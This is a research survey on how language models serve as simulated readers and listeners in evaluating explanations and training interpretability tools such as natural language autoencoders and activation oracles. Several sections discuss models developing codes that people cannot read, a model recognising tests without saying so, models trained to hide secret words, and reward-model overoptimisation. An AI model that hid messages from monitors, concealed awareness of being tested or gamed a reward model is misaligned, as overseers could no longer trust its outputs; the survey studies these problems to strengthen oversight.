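The agents in SimEvals have to learn each task from examples. A general language model can read the instructions and the explanation, so it can take part in a study without training. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o-mini this way to compare explanations of text classifiers. These explanations consist of concepts, which are directions in the classifier's internal activations. The prompt lists the words that activate each concept most and gives the concept's importance for each class. It may also include example texts with the classifier's answers. GPT-4o-mini then predicts the classifier's answers for new texts.

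The team ran 24,560 experimental settings for about $7. Of the methods for finding concepts, non-negative matrix factorization ranked first, followed by sparse autoencoders and independent component analysis. Principal component analysis and singular value decomposition ranked below giving no explanation. Two Gemini models produced similar rankings.

However, language models can agree with one another and still differ from people. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that human participants would produce the same ranking. They cite *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that simulated and human results tend to correlate.

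That work repeated one user study with seven language models as participants. An app judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving or whether a chemical was safe, and explained its output either by its causes or by what would have changed it. Participants rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the app's output for new cases and said how confident they were. The two best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o Mini, each reproduced six of the study's nine statistical conclusions. Qwen matched all the conclusions about prediction and did worst on those about confidence.

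The result on prediction is encouraging because simulatability measures prediction. But it comes from one study of two similar kinds of explanation, and the study's materials may have been in the models' training data. The study also counted matching conclusions, whereas ConSim's ranking depends on a correlation across many explanation methods.

### High scores without an explanation

A language model can often do the classifier's task itself. If it can tell people's occupations from their biographies, for example, it can predict most of a good occupation classifier's answers without knowing anything about the classifier. Poché, Jacovi and colleagues suspected that GPT-4o-mini was doing this, because explanations made no detectable difference when the prompt used the real class names.

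In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026), Poché, Jourdan and colleagues investigated this with newer simulators and two more kinds of explanation, word-importance scores and written reasons. They reproduced the broad ranking of concept methods. They also found that a prompt containing only the task description and class names, with no explanations or examples of the classifier's answers, scored above 0.7 on several datasets.

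Half of the test texts were ones that the classifier got wrong, so always giving the true label would score 0.5. If c is the simulator's agreement with the classifier on the texts that the classifier gets right, and e its agreement on the others, the score is

score = ½c + ½e

Since c can't be more than 1, a score of 0.7 requires e to be at least 0.4. The simulator therefore matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without any information about the classifier. Perhaps many of those texts were ambiguous and misled both the simulator and the classifier, or had the wrong official label and both were right.

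The content of the explanation also seemed to matter little. When the classes were dentist, physician and surgeon, one method described a concept that counted towards dentist as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth, board-certified". SVD's main concept for dentist was "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor, Faculty", which counted against dentist. The first is more informative, yet both methods averaged 0.712. Telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered the scores.

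Poché, Jourdan and colleagues note that this does not show that the simulators don't use the explanations. Explanations brought small gains with three of the four simulators, but the pattern was reversed with Llama 3.1 8B. The gains were clearest for emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the simulator did less well without explanations. Small gains could also mean that the explanations added little information that the simulator didn't already have.

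All the simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did no step-by-step reasoning. Larger models might make better use of explanations, but they would also be better at the classification task itself, so they might rely on the shortcut just as much.

A similar problem appears when the language model writes the explanation. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) had a language model explain classifiers for diabetes, credit risk and reoffending without using tools to examine them. A simulated reader then used these explanations to predict whether a change to the input would raise or lower the classifier's output. The reader was right 74% of the time, more often than with explanations from any of the methods that did examine the classifier.

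To test whether general knowledge was responsible, Kim and colleagues retrained each classifier without its most important feature. For reoffending, that feature was the number of prior crimes, and the score of explanations written without tools fell from 0.78 to 0.54. Guessing would score 0.50. They treat this only as a diagnostic, because retraining changes a classifier in other ways too. General knowledge of an open-world game is little help in predicting what programs that play it with unusual goals, such as not attacking monsters, will do, and explanations written without tools scored just 0.14 on them.

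### Hiding the class names

To prevent the shortcut, ConSim replaced the class names, so that "Surgeon" became "Class_0". The simulator can still recognise a surgeon's biography, but the class names no longer indicate which label is correct. With this change, explanations clearly improved GPT-4o-mini's predictions.

An explanation can produce this improvement by revealing which class is which. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues demonstrated this label leakage with a baseline called classes-as-concepts, in which each concept is one of the classes. The baseline explains the answer "surgeon" with the concept "surgeon", which is useless if the simulator sees the real class names. But when the names are hidden and the answer is "Class_0", the same explanation reveals the class name, which lets the simulator go back to classifying the texts itself.

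Suppose there are three classes and the simulator has no examples, so it can only guess and scores about 0.33. If the classes-as-concepts baseline lets it do as well as it did with the real class names, it scores about 0.71. The apparent gain of 0.38 is far larger than any in the earlier tests, even though the explanation contains nothing about how the classifier reaches its answers. In the actual experiments, this baseline scored highest with every type of prompt that hid the names.

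Removing class names from the explanations would not solve this. "D.D.S." and "teeth" identify the dentist class almost as well as the word "dentist", and the classifier may actually respond to those terms. So we can't tell from a high score how much the simulator learned about the classifier and how much it learned about the labels.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues recommend including classes-as-concepts or a similar baseline whenever a test hides the names. If an explanation method doesn't beat this baseline, its score may be due to leakage. They also recommend including more of the classifier's mistakes, since a simulator that always gives the true label gets all of these wrong. They advise choosing new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily do itself, repeating each test with several simulators, preferably strong ones, and reporting the results and effect size for each.

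### Predicting the answer to a different question

A language model's explanation of its own answer usually states that answer, so Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, tested such explanations on other questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. Counterfactual simulatability is how well an explanation lets people predict the model's answers to such related questions.

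GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in a Muslim-majority country do not commonly eat pork. When asked whether it was hard to find pork belly there, it answered no. The explanation was factually sound, but it would lead a reader to expect the opposite answer to the second question.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues measured precision, the share of predictions from the explanation that match the model's actual answers. They counted only questions for which the explanation implies an answer. A second measure, generality, is higher when these questions are more varied. Explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. Precision was unrelated to how correct and coherent people found the explanations. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also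 treats an explanation's plausibility and its usefulness as separate qualities.

In *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the method to longer outputs. They split each explanation into separate points and checked whether the points reappeared when the model handled a new case. About 80% to 90% of the points did in news summaries, but only 50% to 60% did in medical suggestions.

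Both teams also tried a language model in place of the human annotators. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the table, the figures for summaries and medical suggestions are averages over three annotators.

| Task | Between people | Between people and model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
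| Choosing the preferred response, GPT-4 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| News summaries, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Medical suggestions, GPT-4 Turbo | 0.74 | 0.65 |

The models agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, except on medical suggestions. But the annotators were following rules designed to make their answers consistent. In the first two tasks, they had to decide what an explanation logically implied, and in the last two, they had to check whether particular points appeared in a text. The results are therefore good evidence that a model can apply the rules, but weaker evidence about what people would expect of a system if they read its explanations without such rules.

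### Gains for people and for language models

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added a baseline without explanations, which the two earlier studies lacked. A reader first sees a question, a model's answer and a follow-up question, and predicts the model's answer to the follow-up. In the second phase, the reader also sees the model's explanation of its original answer. Hong and Roth used seven sets of follow-up questions. Language models wrote three of them, and the other four came from controlled edits, such as changing "all birds" to "some birds" or adding a relevant fact.

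Two language models acted as readers. The paper calls them judges, although their task is to predict an answer, not rate one. Explanations raised accuracy by about 0.30 for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5, and by about 0.15 for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. Twenty-eight student volunteers then received a subset of the items, all with explanations from GPT-4. Their accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.634, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

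Part of this difference arises because the judges could decline to guess, which counted as wrong, while the volunteers always had to choose. In one typical condition, the weaker judge made a prediction for 44% of items without explanations and for 77% with them. Its accuracy on those items rose only from 0.81 to 0.85, so nearly nine-tenths of its overall gain came from guessing more often. If it had tossed a coin for every item it skipped, its overall accuracy would have risen from 0.637 to 0.773, a gain of 0.136 instead of 0.301. That is still far from the human result, since the volunteers did slightly worse with explanations on the same follow-up questions.

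The judges' predictions also often differed from the volunteers' on the same item. The weaker judge's agreement rate was 0.60 without explanations and 0.59 with them, and the stronger judge's was 0.57 in both phases. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, an agreement rate of 0.60 would correspond to a kappa of only 0.20. Explanations helped the volunteers most on follow-up questions that added a fact, with a gain of 0.06, but barely helped the stronger judge on these questions because it already did well on them.

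These results are consistent with those from SimEvals, where a few explanation methods helped both simulated agents and people much more than the rest did. Hong and Roth also found gains for both judges and people, but a researcher who relied on the judges would have expected explanations to help people many times more than they did. With only 28 volunteers, the human gain of 0.02 could be due to chance.

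The explanations had a much larger effect on the volunteers' confidence, which rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One volunteer changed a correct prediction about police officers because of an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A test that records only a simulated reader's accuracy would miss this increase in confidence. Asking the simulated reader how confident it is may not help much, since the language models in the study by Bombassei De Bona and colleagues matched people worst on confidence.

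## What happens when a system is trained against a learned listener

In the tests described so far, a model reader scores an existing explanation. A training program can also use the score as a reward, so that a system learns to produce whatever text the model reader scores highly. This training needs no human readers, but it can raise the score without helping people.

Suppose that a speaker's reward for sending message m about state s is the logarithm of the probability that a model listener then gives to s. This reward has two parts:

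log p_model(s | m) = log p_people(s | m) + [log p_model(s | m) − log p_people(s | m)]

The first part measures how well people would understand the message, and the part in brackets measures how much better the model understands it than they would. Training increases the total, whichever part the increase comes from. In the colour game, people who hear "green" give a teal target a probability of 0.40. If a listener network reads the made-up word "zib" as teal with probability 0.95, the speaker gets a higher reward for saying "zib", even though people who hear it have only a one-in-three chance of picking the target. Researchers call it drift when words come to mean something to a model listener that they do not mean to people.

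### Captions that only one listener understands

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) measured drift with cartoon scenes like those in Andreas and Klein's caption experiment. A speaker network described one of two scenes, and a listener network tried to pick the described scene. The speaker's reward was 1 if the listener chose correctly and −1 if it didn't. Each speaker trained together with its own listener. The researchers then tested the speaker's messages on that listener, on a frozen listener that had learned from human captions, and on people, who gave 400 answers per speaker. The table shows the share of correct choices on pairs of similar scenes, where random guessing would score 0.50.

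| How the speaker learned | Its own listener | Frozen listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| From captions only | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| From the reward only | 0.98 | – | 0.50 |
| Captions, then reward | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Captions, then reward with a Kullback–Leibler penalty | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Captions and reward together | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Reward chooses among 20 captions, scored directly | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
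| Reward chooses among 20 captions, scored with a built-in listener model | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The speaker that scored best with its own listener had never learned English, so it was useless to people. Starting with a speaker trained on English helped, but training with the reward damaged its English. One caption began "it is camping" and then kept repeating "camping". Penalizing the speaker for moving away from the original captioner raised people's accuracy from 0.62 to 0.69, still below the 0.78 they reached with the original captioner without the reward. People did best when the captioner stayed fixed and the reward affected only which of its captions was chosen. Even then, some choices were odd, such as "the tent is in the tree", where "tree" apparently meant the ground.

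Anyone who reads the captions can see these errors. To test whether drift can occur without them, Lazaridou and colleagues had the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was fluent and true. When the reward could change only the choice of caption, the co-trained listener was right 88% of the time and people were right 92% of the time. When the reward could also change the networks both players used to process the images, the listener's accuracy rose to 96% and people's fell to 88%.

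In one game, the speaker's caption, "Mike has a hat", was true of both scenes. People could only guess which scene it meant, but the listener picked correctly. The caption had presumably gained an extra meaning for the two networks, such as a yellow hat or a darker picture. Lazaridou and colleagues call this pragmatic drift, and point out that it is the hardest kind of drift to detect automatically.

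People's score fell only slightly, from 92% to 88%, which is a little less than two standard errors if each figure comes from 400 answers, as in the main test. They still did better than with a randomly chosen human caption, which gave 81%. The listener's score changed more, rising by eight points with no benefit to people.

### Overconfident listeners

In the caption experiment, the speaker and listener could adapt to each other. Wang, White and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers*, found severe drift even when the listener's weights were frozen while the speaker trained. The speaker had to identify one of three pictures of coloured shapes for the listener, which had already learned from correct descriptions such as "blue circle".

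With a vocabulary of 15 words, all for shapes and colours, the speaker succeeded in 90% of new games with the listener it was trained with and 80% with a listener it had not trained with. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 51,000 tokens, it succeeded in 94% of new games with the training listener but only 36% with the unfamiliar one, where guessing would give 33%. Only 1% of the tokens it used came from the vocabulary of the shape descriptions.

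Wang and colleagues traced this to the listener's overconfidence. Given nonsense, an ideal listener would spread its probability evenly over the three pictures, but the trained network was nearly certain of one of them. The speaker could therefore earn reward easily by finding a nonsense phrase that made the listener certain of the right picture. In the first section, overconfidence also made a listener model a poor approximation to people's beliefs.

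The remedy was to train the speaker against the average prediction of up to 30 listeners, each with different training data and a different random start:

L(t | u) = (1/n) × sum over all n listeners of L_j(t | u)

Suppose a speaker's loss is −log L, where L is the average probability that its listeners give the target picture. A nonsense phrase makes one listener 98% certain of the target, but 29 others give the target a probability of one third on average, because each is confident about a different picture. The phrase has a loss of 0.02 with the first listener alone, but 1.04 with all 30, whose average is 0.35. A plain English description that every listener understands with 95% certainty has a loss of 0.05, so the speaker does better with English when it is trained against all 30.

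With 30 listeners, the gap between training and unfamiliar listeners closed, and 48% of the speaker's tokens came from the shape vocabulary. Randomly switching off parts of a single network, which takes less compute to produce varied predictions, did not help. The unfamiliar listeners were also networks trained on the same kind of data, so the experiment doesn't establish that people would understand the speaker. An ensemble lowers the reward only where its members disagree, so the speaker can still exploit a phrase that all 30 listeners misread in the same way.

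### Training the listener first

Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, studied a similar problem with a teacher network that picks examples and a student network that guesses the concept. If the two train jointly, they can settle on any code that works, such as a picture of a giraffe for "dog". Milli et al. instead trained the student on random examples of each concept, froze it, and then trained the teacher.

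In one task, the student had to infer the edges of a rectangle from two points. The jointly trained teacher chose points with no recognisable pattern, but its student still inferred the rectangle. The teacher trained after its student chose points close to opposite corners, as human teachers tend to do. No rule required the points to lie inside the rectangle, but the student had only seen points inside, so no others would have worked. Milli and colleagues judged the examples by how closely they matched strategies a person would design and by how well they taught people, and report success on both measures.

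Training the student first and then training both networks jointly produced results no more interpretable than joint training from the start. Starting with a sensible student was therefore not enough in these tasks, and the student had to stay fixed.

Freezing the listener also has limits. When Lazaridou and colleagues used their frozen listener only as a test in the shape game, the listener and people both had an accuracy of 0.81 with the speaker that scored captions directly. When they used it as the reward, its accuracy rose to 0.93 but people's rose only to 0.86, so it had become a less accurate guide to how well people understood the speaker.

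A frozen listener may also understand text that people find unnatural. In *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues, 2025), a speaker summarized a passage and a frozen language model answered a question from the summary alone. The reward was higher for correct answers and lower for long summaries. The speaker learned to leave out function words such as "the", so its summaries read like telegrams. Penalizing text to which the listener assigned low probability, rather than penalizing length, kept the grammar close to that of the original model.

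### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoders described in the first section consist of two copies of a language model, trained together. One copy describes activations in words, and the other rebuilds the activations from those descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call them the verbalizer and the reconstructor. The verbalizer receives a prompt to describe a vector, with the activation substituted for a placeholder. The reconstructor runs only up to the layer the activation came from.

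If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the reconstructed vector, then

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖² over many activations and descriptions

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. In the version for open-weight models, each training step works as follows:

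1. Take a batch of activations from ordinary text and scale each to length 1.
2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of each activation.
3. Reward each description with minus its squared error, and make the verbalizer more likely to produce those that beat the others for the same activation.
4. Adjust the reconstructor so that R(z) comes closer to h on the same descriptions.

Training can't begin this way with two untrained copies, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. After this step alone, the reconstructions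 explain 30% to 40% of the variance. The researchers acknowledge that the summaries introduce unknown biases, since they are one model's guess at what another model is computing.

In some early runs without this start, the descriptions became garbled while reconstruction kept improving. The later training also includes a Kullback–Leibler penalty for moving away from the verbalizer's starting behaviour. It serves the same purpose as the penalty in the caption experiment, which reduced drift but did not prevent it.

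One language model wrote the summaries, another reads the descriptions, and the reward is a distance between two vectors, so it doesn't depend on any person's understanding.

### Whether the words keep their ordinary meaning

If the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code, rewording a description should destroy the message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Each change reduced the explained variance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow over training. Shortening the descriptions to two or three sentences or removing contradictions reduced it more, but these changes also remove information.

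*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) repeated the test on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. A language model outside the pair rewrote each description without changing its meaning. The paper measured damage by how far the reconstruction moved, as a percentage of its distance from the reconstruction for a different conversation. The median damage was 2.1%, but one rewrite in twenty caused more than 25%. Shuffling the words of a description caused 15.2%. This doesn't necessarily mean the descriptions contain a code, because English also depends on word order.

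Editing a description gives further evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended a couplet about a carrot with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, reconstructed activations from the old and new descriptions, and added the difference to the model's real activation. The couplet then ended with "mouse" or "house" roughly half the time. Adding the difference might only have made the word "mouse" more likely, so a second experiment avoided naming the desired output. A system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers much more common. The original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, but the edit had the effect a reader of English would expect.

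These tests are good evidence against a code based on wording, but they can't detect words that keep their ordinary sense while also working as hints. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a source, *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the text did not mention. If this title helps the reconstructor recover the topic, a French translation of the description will help just as much, and French readers will be misled too. As with "Mike has a hat", the listener gets something from the words that people don't.

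Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used descriptions of activations to find conversations that Claude Opus 4.6 represented as tests without saying so in its answers. A language model graded whether each description referred to a test. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them. This checks how the language model reads the descriptions, but not whether the descriptions are true of the activations.

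The program counted a conversation as a suspected test if the grader flagged any of 50 descriptions from it. If the disagreements in the remaining 3% were all random false alarms, this rule would have flagged 78% of ordinary conversations. It flagged only two of 50 coding conversations, both about designing evaluations, so most of the disagreements probably concerned borderline descriptions.

The evidence that the descriptions correspond to something real is indirect. The rule flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those, no written answer mentioned a test. The rate rose when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards its representation of being tested, and fell when they pushed the other way. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged. The researchers therefore use the rate to compare evaluations, not to measure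 the model's degree of belief.

### False claims in the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions often contain confabulations, their term for false claims about the text the model was processing. Claims about the general theme are right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recur at neighbouring words are more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim harms reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to identify individual false claims.

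They therefore read the descriptions mainly for recurring themes, and this has led to correct conclusions. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt reached "vodka", its most obvious Russian cue. The team suspected faulty training data and later found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer.

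In September 2026, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured usefulness and truth separately. One model reader saw only a description and answered questions about the original text, such as its topic or tense. It also had to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates. Another saw both the description and the text, split the description into separate claims and checked each claim against the text. Here are the results for the four autoencoders that Anthropic released:

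| Model described | Questions answered correctly | Continuation picked correctly | Claims unsupported or contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can be mostly false and still useful, because wrong details can carry information. One text gave a singer's stage name and then his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. A description from a Qwen autoencoder gave his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but they make it obvious that the text is about someone's real name. A reader can use this to pick the right continuation and still believe something false.

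The descriptions also carry some information beyond the theme. Lek and colleagues built pairs of texts such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book", then asked who lent the book. They compared the probability the reader gave to the correct answer when it had the right description and when it had the other text's description. The right description made the correct answer about 1.8 to 3 times as probable at the start of training, and between 3 and 11 times as probable within a few hundred steps. Part of the rise could come from the wrong descriptions becoming more misleading.

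A language model did all the reading and checking, so these figures also come from a proxy for human readers. The claim check may be too strict, because it counts any claim that the text doesn't support, which could include a correct statement about what the model is about to write. Giving one singer three different real names would still be an error.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but when Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open-weight models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as reconstruction improved. The two studies used different models and checking methods, but better reconstruction did not make the descriptions more truthful in either.

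### Information that reconstruction does not reward

Lek and colleagues use an example with four directions to show that the reconstruction loss can ignore useful information. Suppose an activation points right, left, up or down with equal probability, and a description reveals only that it is horizontal. This halves the possibilities. But the reconstructor has to return a single vector of length 1, and the best it can do depends only on μ, the average of the activations that fit the description:

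smallest expected loss = 2 − 2‖μ‖

With "horizontal", right and left cancel out, so μ is zero and the loss is 2, the same as with no description. "Right or up" also halves the possibilities, but μ is (½, ½), which has length 0.71, and the loss falls to 0.59. Training therefore rewards only "right or up", although the two descriptions are equally informative. Belief matching, the method for translating agents' messages, avoids this problem because it compares probability distributions over states, and "horizontal" changes the distribution even though it doesn't change the average.

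To reward descriptions like "horizontal", Lek and colleagues' method, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, the reconstructor can use "horizontal" to rule out up and correctly choose right. Compared with autoencoders they trained in the usual way, Flow-NLA reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma and from 81% to 73% for Apertus. Accuracy on questions about the text changed by less than one percentage point. Predictions of whether the model would answer, refuse or ask for clarification became less accurate for Qwen and Apertus and more accurate for Gemma.

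Most claims were still unsupported. The new reward depends only on recovering the activation, so a false detail that helps recover it will still earn reward. The four-direction example proves that the original loss misses some information, but it doesn't prove that this is why the verbalizers invent names.

### Telling a true description from a false one

A description can identify an activation without being true of it. Denamganaï argues that training an autoencoder rewards only identification. The descriptions have to distinguish one activation from others, but the loss never compares true and false descriptions of the same activation.

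To test this, he used the reconstructor as the listener. It turned each candidate description into a vector and picked the candidate whose vector was closest to the real activation. For each of 40 conversations, he compared the verbalizer's own description with descriptions of eight other conversations, and the reconstructor picked the right one in all 320 comparisons. Then a language model altered one claim in the description, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The reconstructor picked the original over these altered versions only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points and a chance level of 50%.

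The altered claim hardly affected the reconstruction. On average, it increased the angle between the reconstruction and the real activation by 0.06 degrees, compared with 1.78 degrees for a light paraphrase that kept every claim true and almost 24 degrees for the description of another conversation. The reconstructor was therefore more sensitive to wording than to whether the claims were true.

However, Denamganaï assumed that the verbalizer's original description was true. Lek and colleagues found that more than 90% of the claims from the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B were unsupported or contradicted. If Denamganaï's descriptions were similar, many of the alterations replaced one false detail with another, and the reconstructor could not be expected to favour the original. The 60.2% figure could then underestimate how well the reconstructor recognises a true claim. The result would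 still be poor for the tool, because in those cases a reader would have no true claim to rely on.

All of the alterations concerned facts that anyone could check in the conversation. The experiment did not test claims about what a model plans or intends, which are the claims that people who oversee AI systems would most like to check.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations and answers questions about them. It is trained on examples with known answers rather than on a listener's success, so it has no partner to develop a code with. People still have to decide when to believe its answers. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues retrained their verbalizers as oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by up to 10 points, and the oracles confidently made up some answers based on the question's wording.

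Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested whether an oracle's confidence can distinguish its right answers from wrong ones. They used models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without writing it. The oracle received activations from such a model and had to name the word, which was one of 20. The table gives, for three of the five methods they compared, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A useless measure would score 0.50.

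| Source of the confidence | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number that the oracle writes | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.89 |
| Scoring each of the 20 candidate words | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time, whether it was right or wrong. Scoring the candidates also raised accuracy, from 22–43% to 53–65%, because most wrong answers in free text were words like "secret" that were not on the list. But an auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list of candidates. Agreement among samples can be measured without a list, but it will also be high when the oracle consistently gives the same wrong answer.

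Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that training can produce blind spots of this kind. Training an oracle on the activations of a model with a secret word made it worse at finding that word, though they had expected it to become especially good at this. When the tested models gave hints and had trained only on the secret-word task, an oracle trained on the original model named the word 94% of the time. The rate was 71% for oracles trained on models with other secret words and 35% for those trained on a model with the same secret word.

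A simple classifier could still detect the word inside the oracle, but the oracle failed to turn it into an answer. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word's trace because it was present in every training example and so never helped determine the right answer. The differences were smaller for models that refused to discuss the secret at all. Adapting an oracle to the model under investigation could therefore make it worse at finding what the investigator is looking for.

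### Rewarding a separate reader's answers

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) replaces the reconstructor with a reader whose weights are frozen, Qwen3-32B. The system tries to recover the original text from an activation. The reader answers one question about the gist and one about a detail using only the recovered text, then grades its answers against the original. The reward combines these grades with a count of correctly recovered names and numbers. The system learns from pairs of its own outputs to prefer the one with the higher reward.

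For activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the average score on the questions rose from 0.458 to 0.608 after four rounds, compared with 0.492 for the best earlier method. An invented name lowers the reward, so the reward addresses truthfulness more directly than reconstruction does. But Qwen3-32B provided both the reward and the test scores, so some of the gain may come from adapting to that reader. Zhao and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-mini to score outputs on harmful requests and clinical summaries, which were unlike the training texts. On these, the system recovered the general intent better than the earlier methods and invented patients' names far less often, so at least part of the improvement does not depend on Qwen3-32B.

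The outputs also became repetitive. The share of outputs in which at least half of the four-word sequences were repeats rose from 0.6% to 28% for Llama and from 0.3% to 56% for Mistral-Small-24B. Question-answering scores rose throughout, so the repetition evidently did not stop Qwen3-32B from finding the answers. Zhao and colleagues did not test how well people could read the same text.

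## Simulated human judges in the oversight of AI

Zhao and colleagues rewarded their system when a model reader could answer questions from its output. Chatbot developers more often base the reward on a model that judges answers. They ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and use it to score many more answers that nobody reads. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) lists summarization, question answering and general assistance as tasks for which developers have used reward models.

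A reward model gives each answer a number, r. The gap between two numbers determines how likely people are to prefer one answer to the other:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

For each human comparison, the training loss is

loss = −log P(people prefer the chosen answer to the rejected one)

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the model predicts that people will prefer A with probability 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if a crowd worker chooses A and 1.31 if the worker chooses B. If seven workers in ten choose A, the average loss is lowest when the scores differ by 0.85, which gives A a probability of 0.7. The difference therefore reflects only how the votes divide, so an answer that seven in ten prefer because it sounds confident gets the same lead as one they prefer because it is correct.

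### Over-optimising a reward model

Training a language model against a reward model can keep raising the reward model's score after people have stopped liking the answers any better. Measuring this with people would have required a very large number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

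They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method, best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one that the small model scores highest. To measure how far either method had moved the language model from its starting point, they used d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. These formulas fitted the gold scores:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

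reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The constants α and β depend on the small reward model's size and training data. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score peaks at 1.00 when d is 2, or about 150 answers. With 60,000 answers it falls to 0.66, although the small model gives the chosen answer the highest score. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

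Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons did not. A Kullback–Leibler penalty, which had reduced drift in the caption game, had only the same effect as stopping training earlier. At any distance from the starting point, the penalty did not improve the gold score, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings.

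Random error in the small model could not easily explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the small model's score were the gold score plus independent noise, with the gold score and the noise both normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point from the small model would then bring half a point of gold score on average. The gold score would rise more slowly than the small model's score, but it would never fall. So either the noise had a different distribution or the small model made systematic errors that training exploited.

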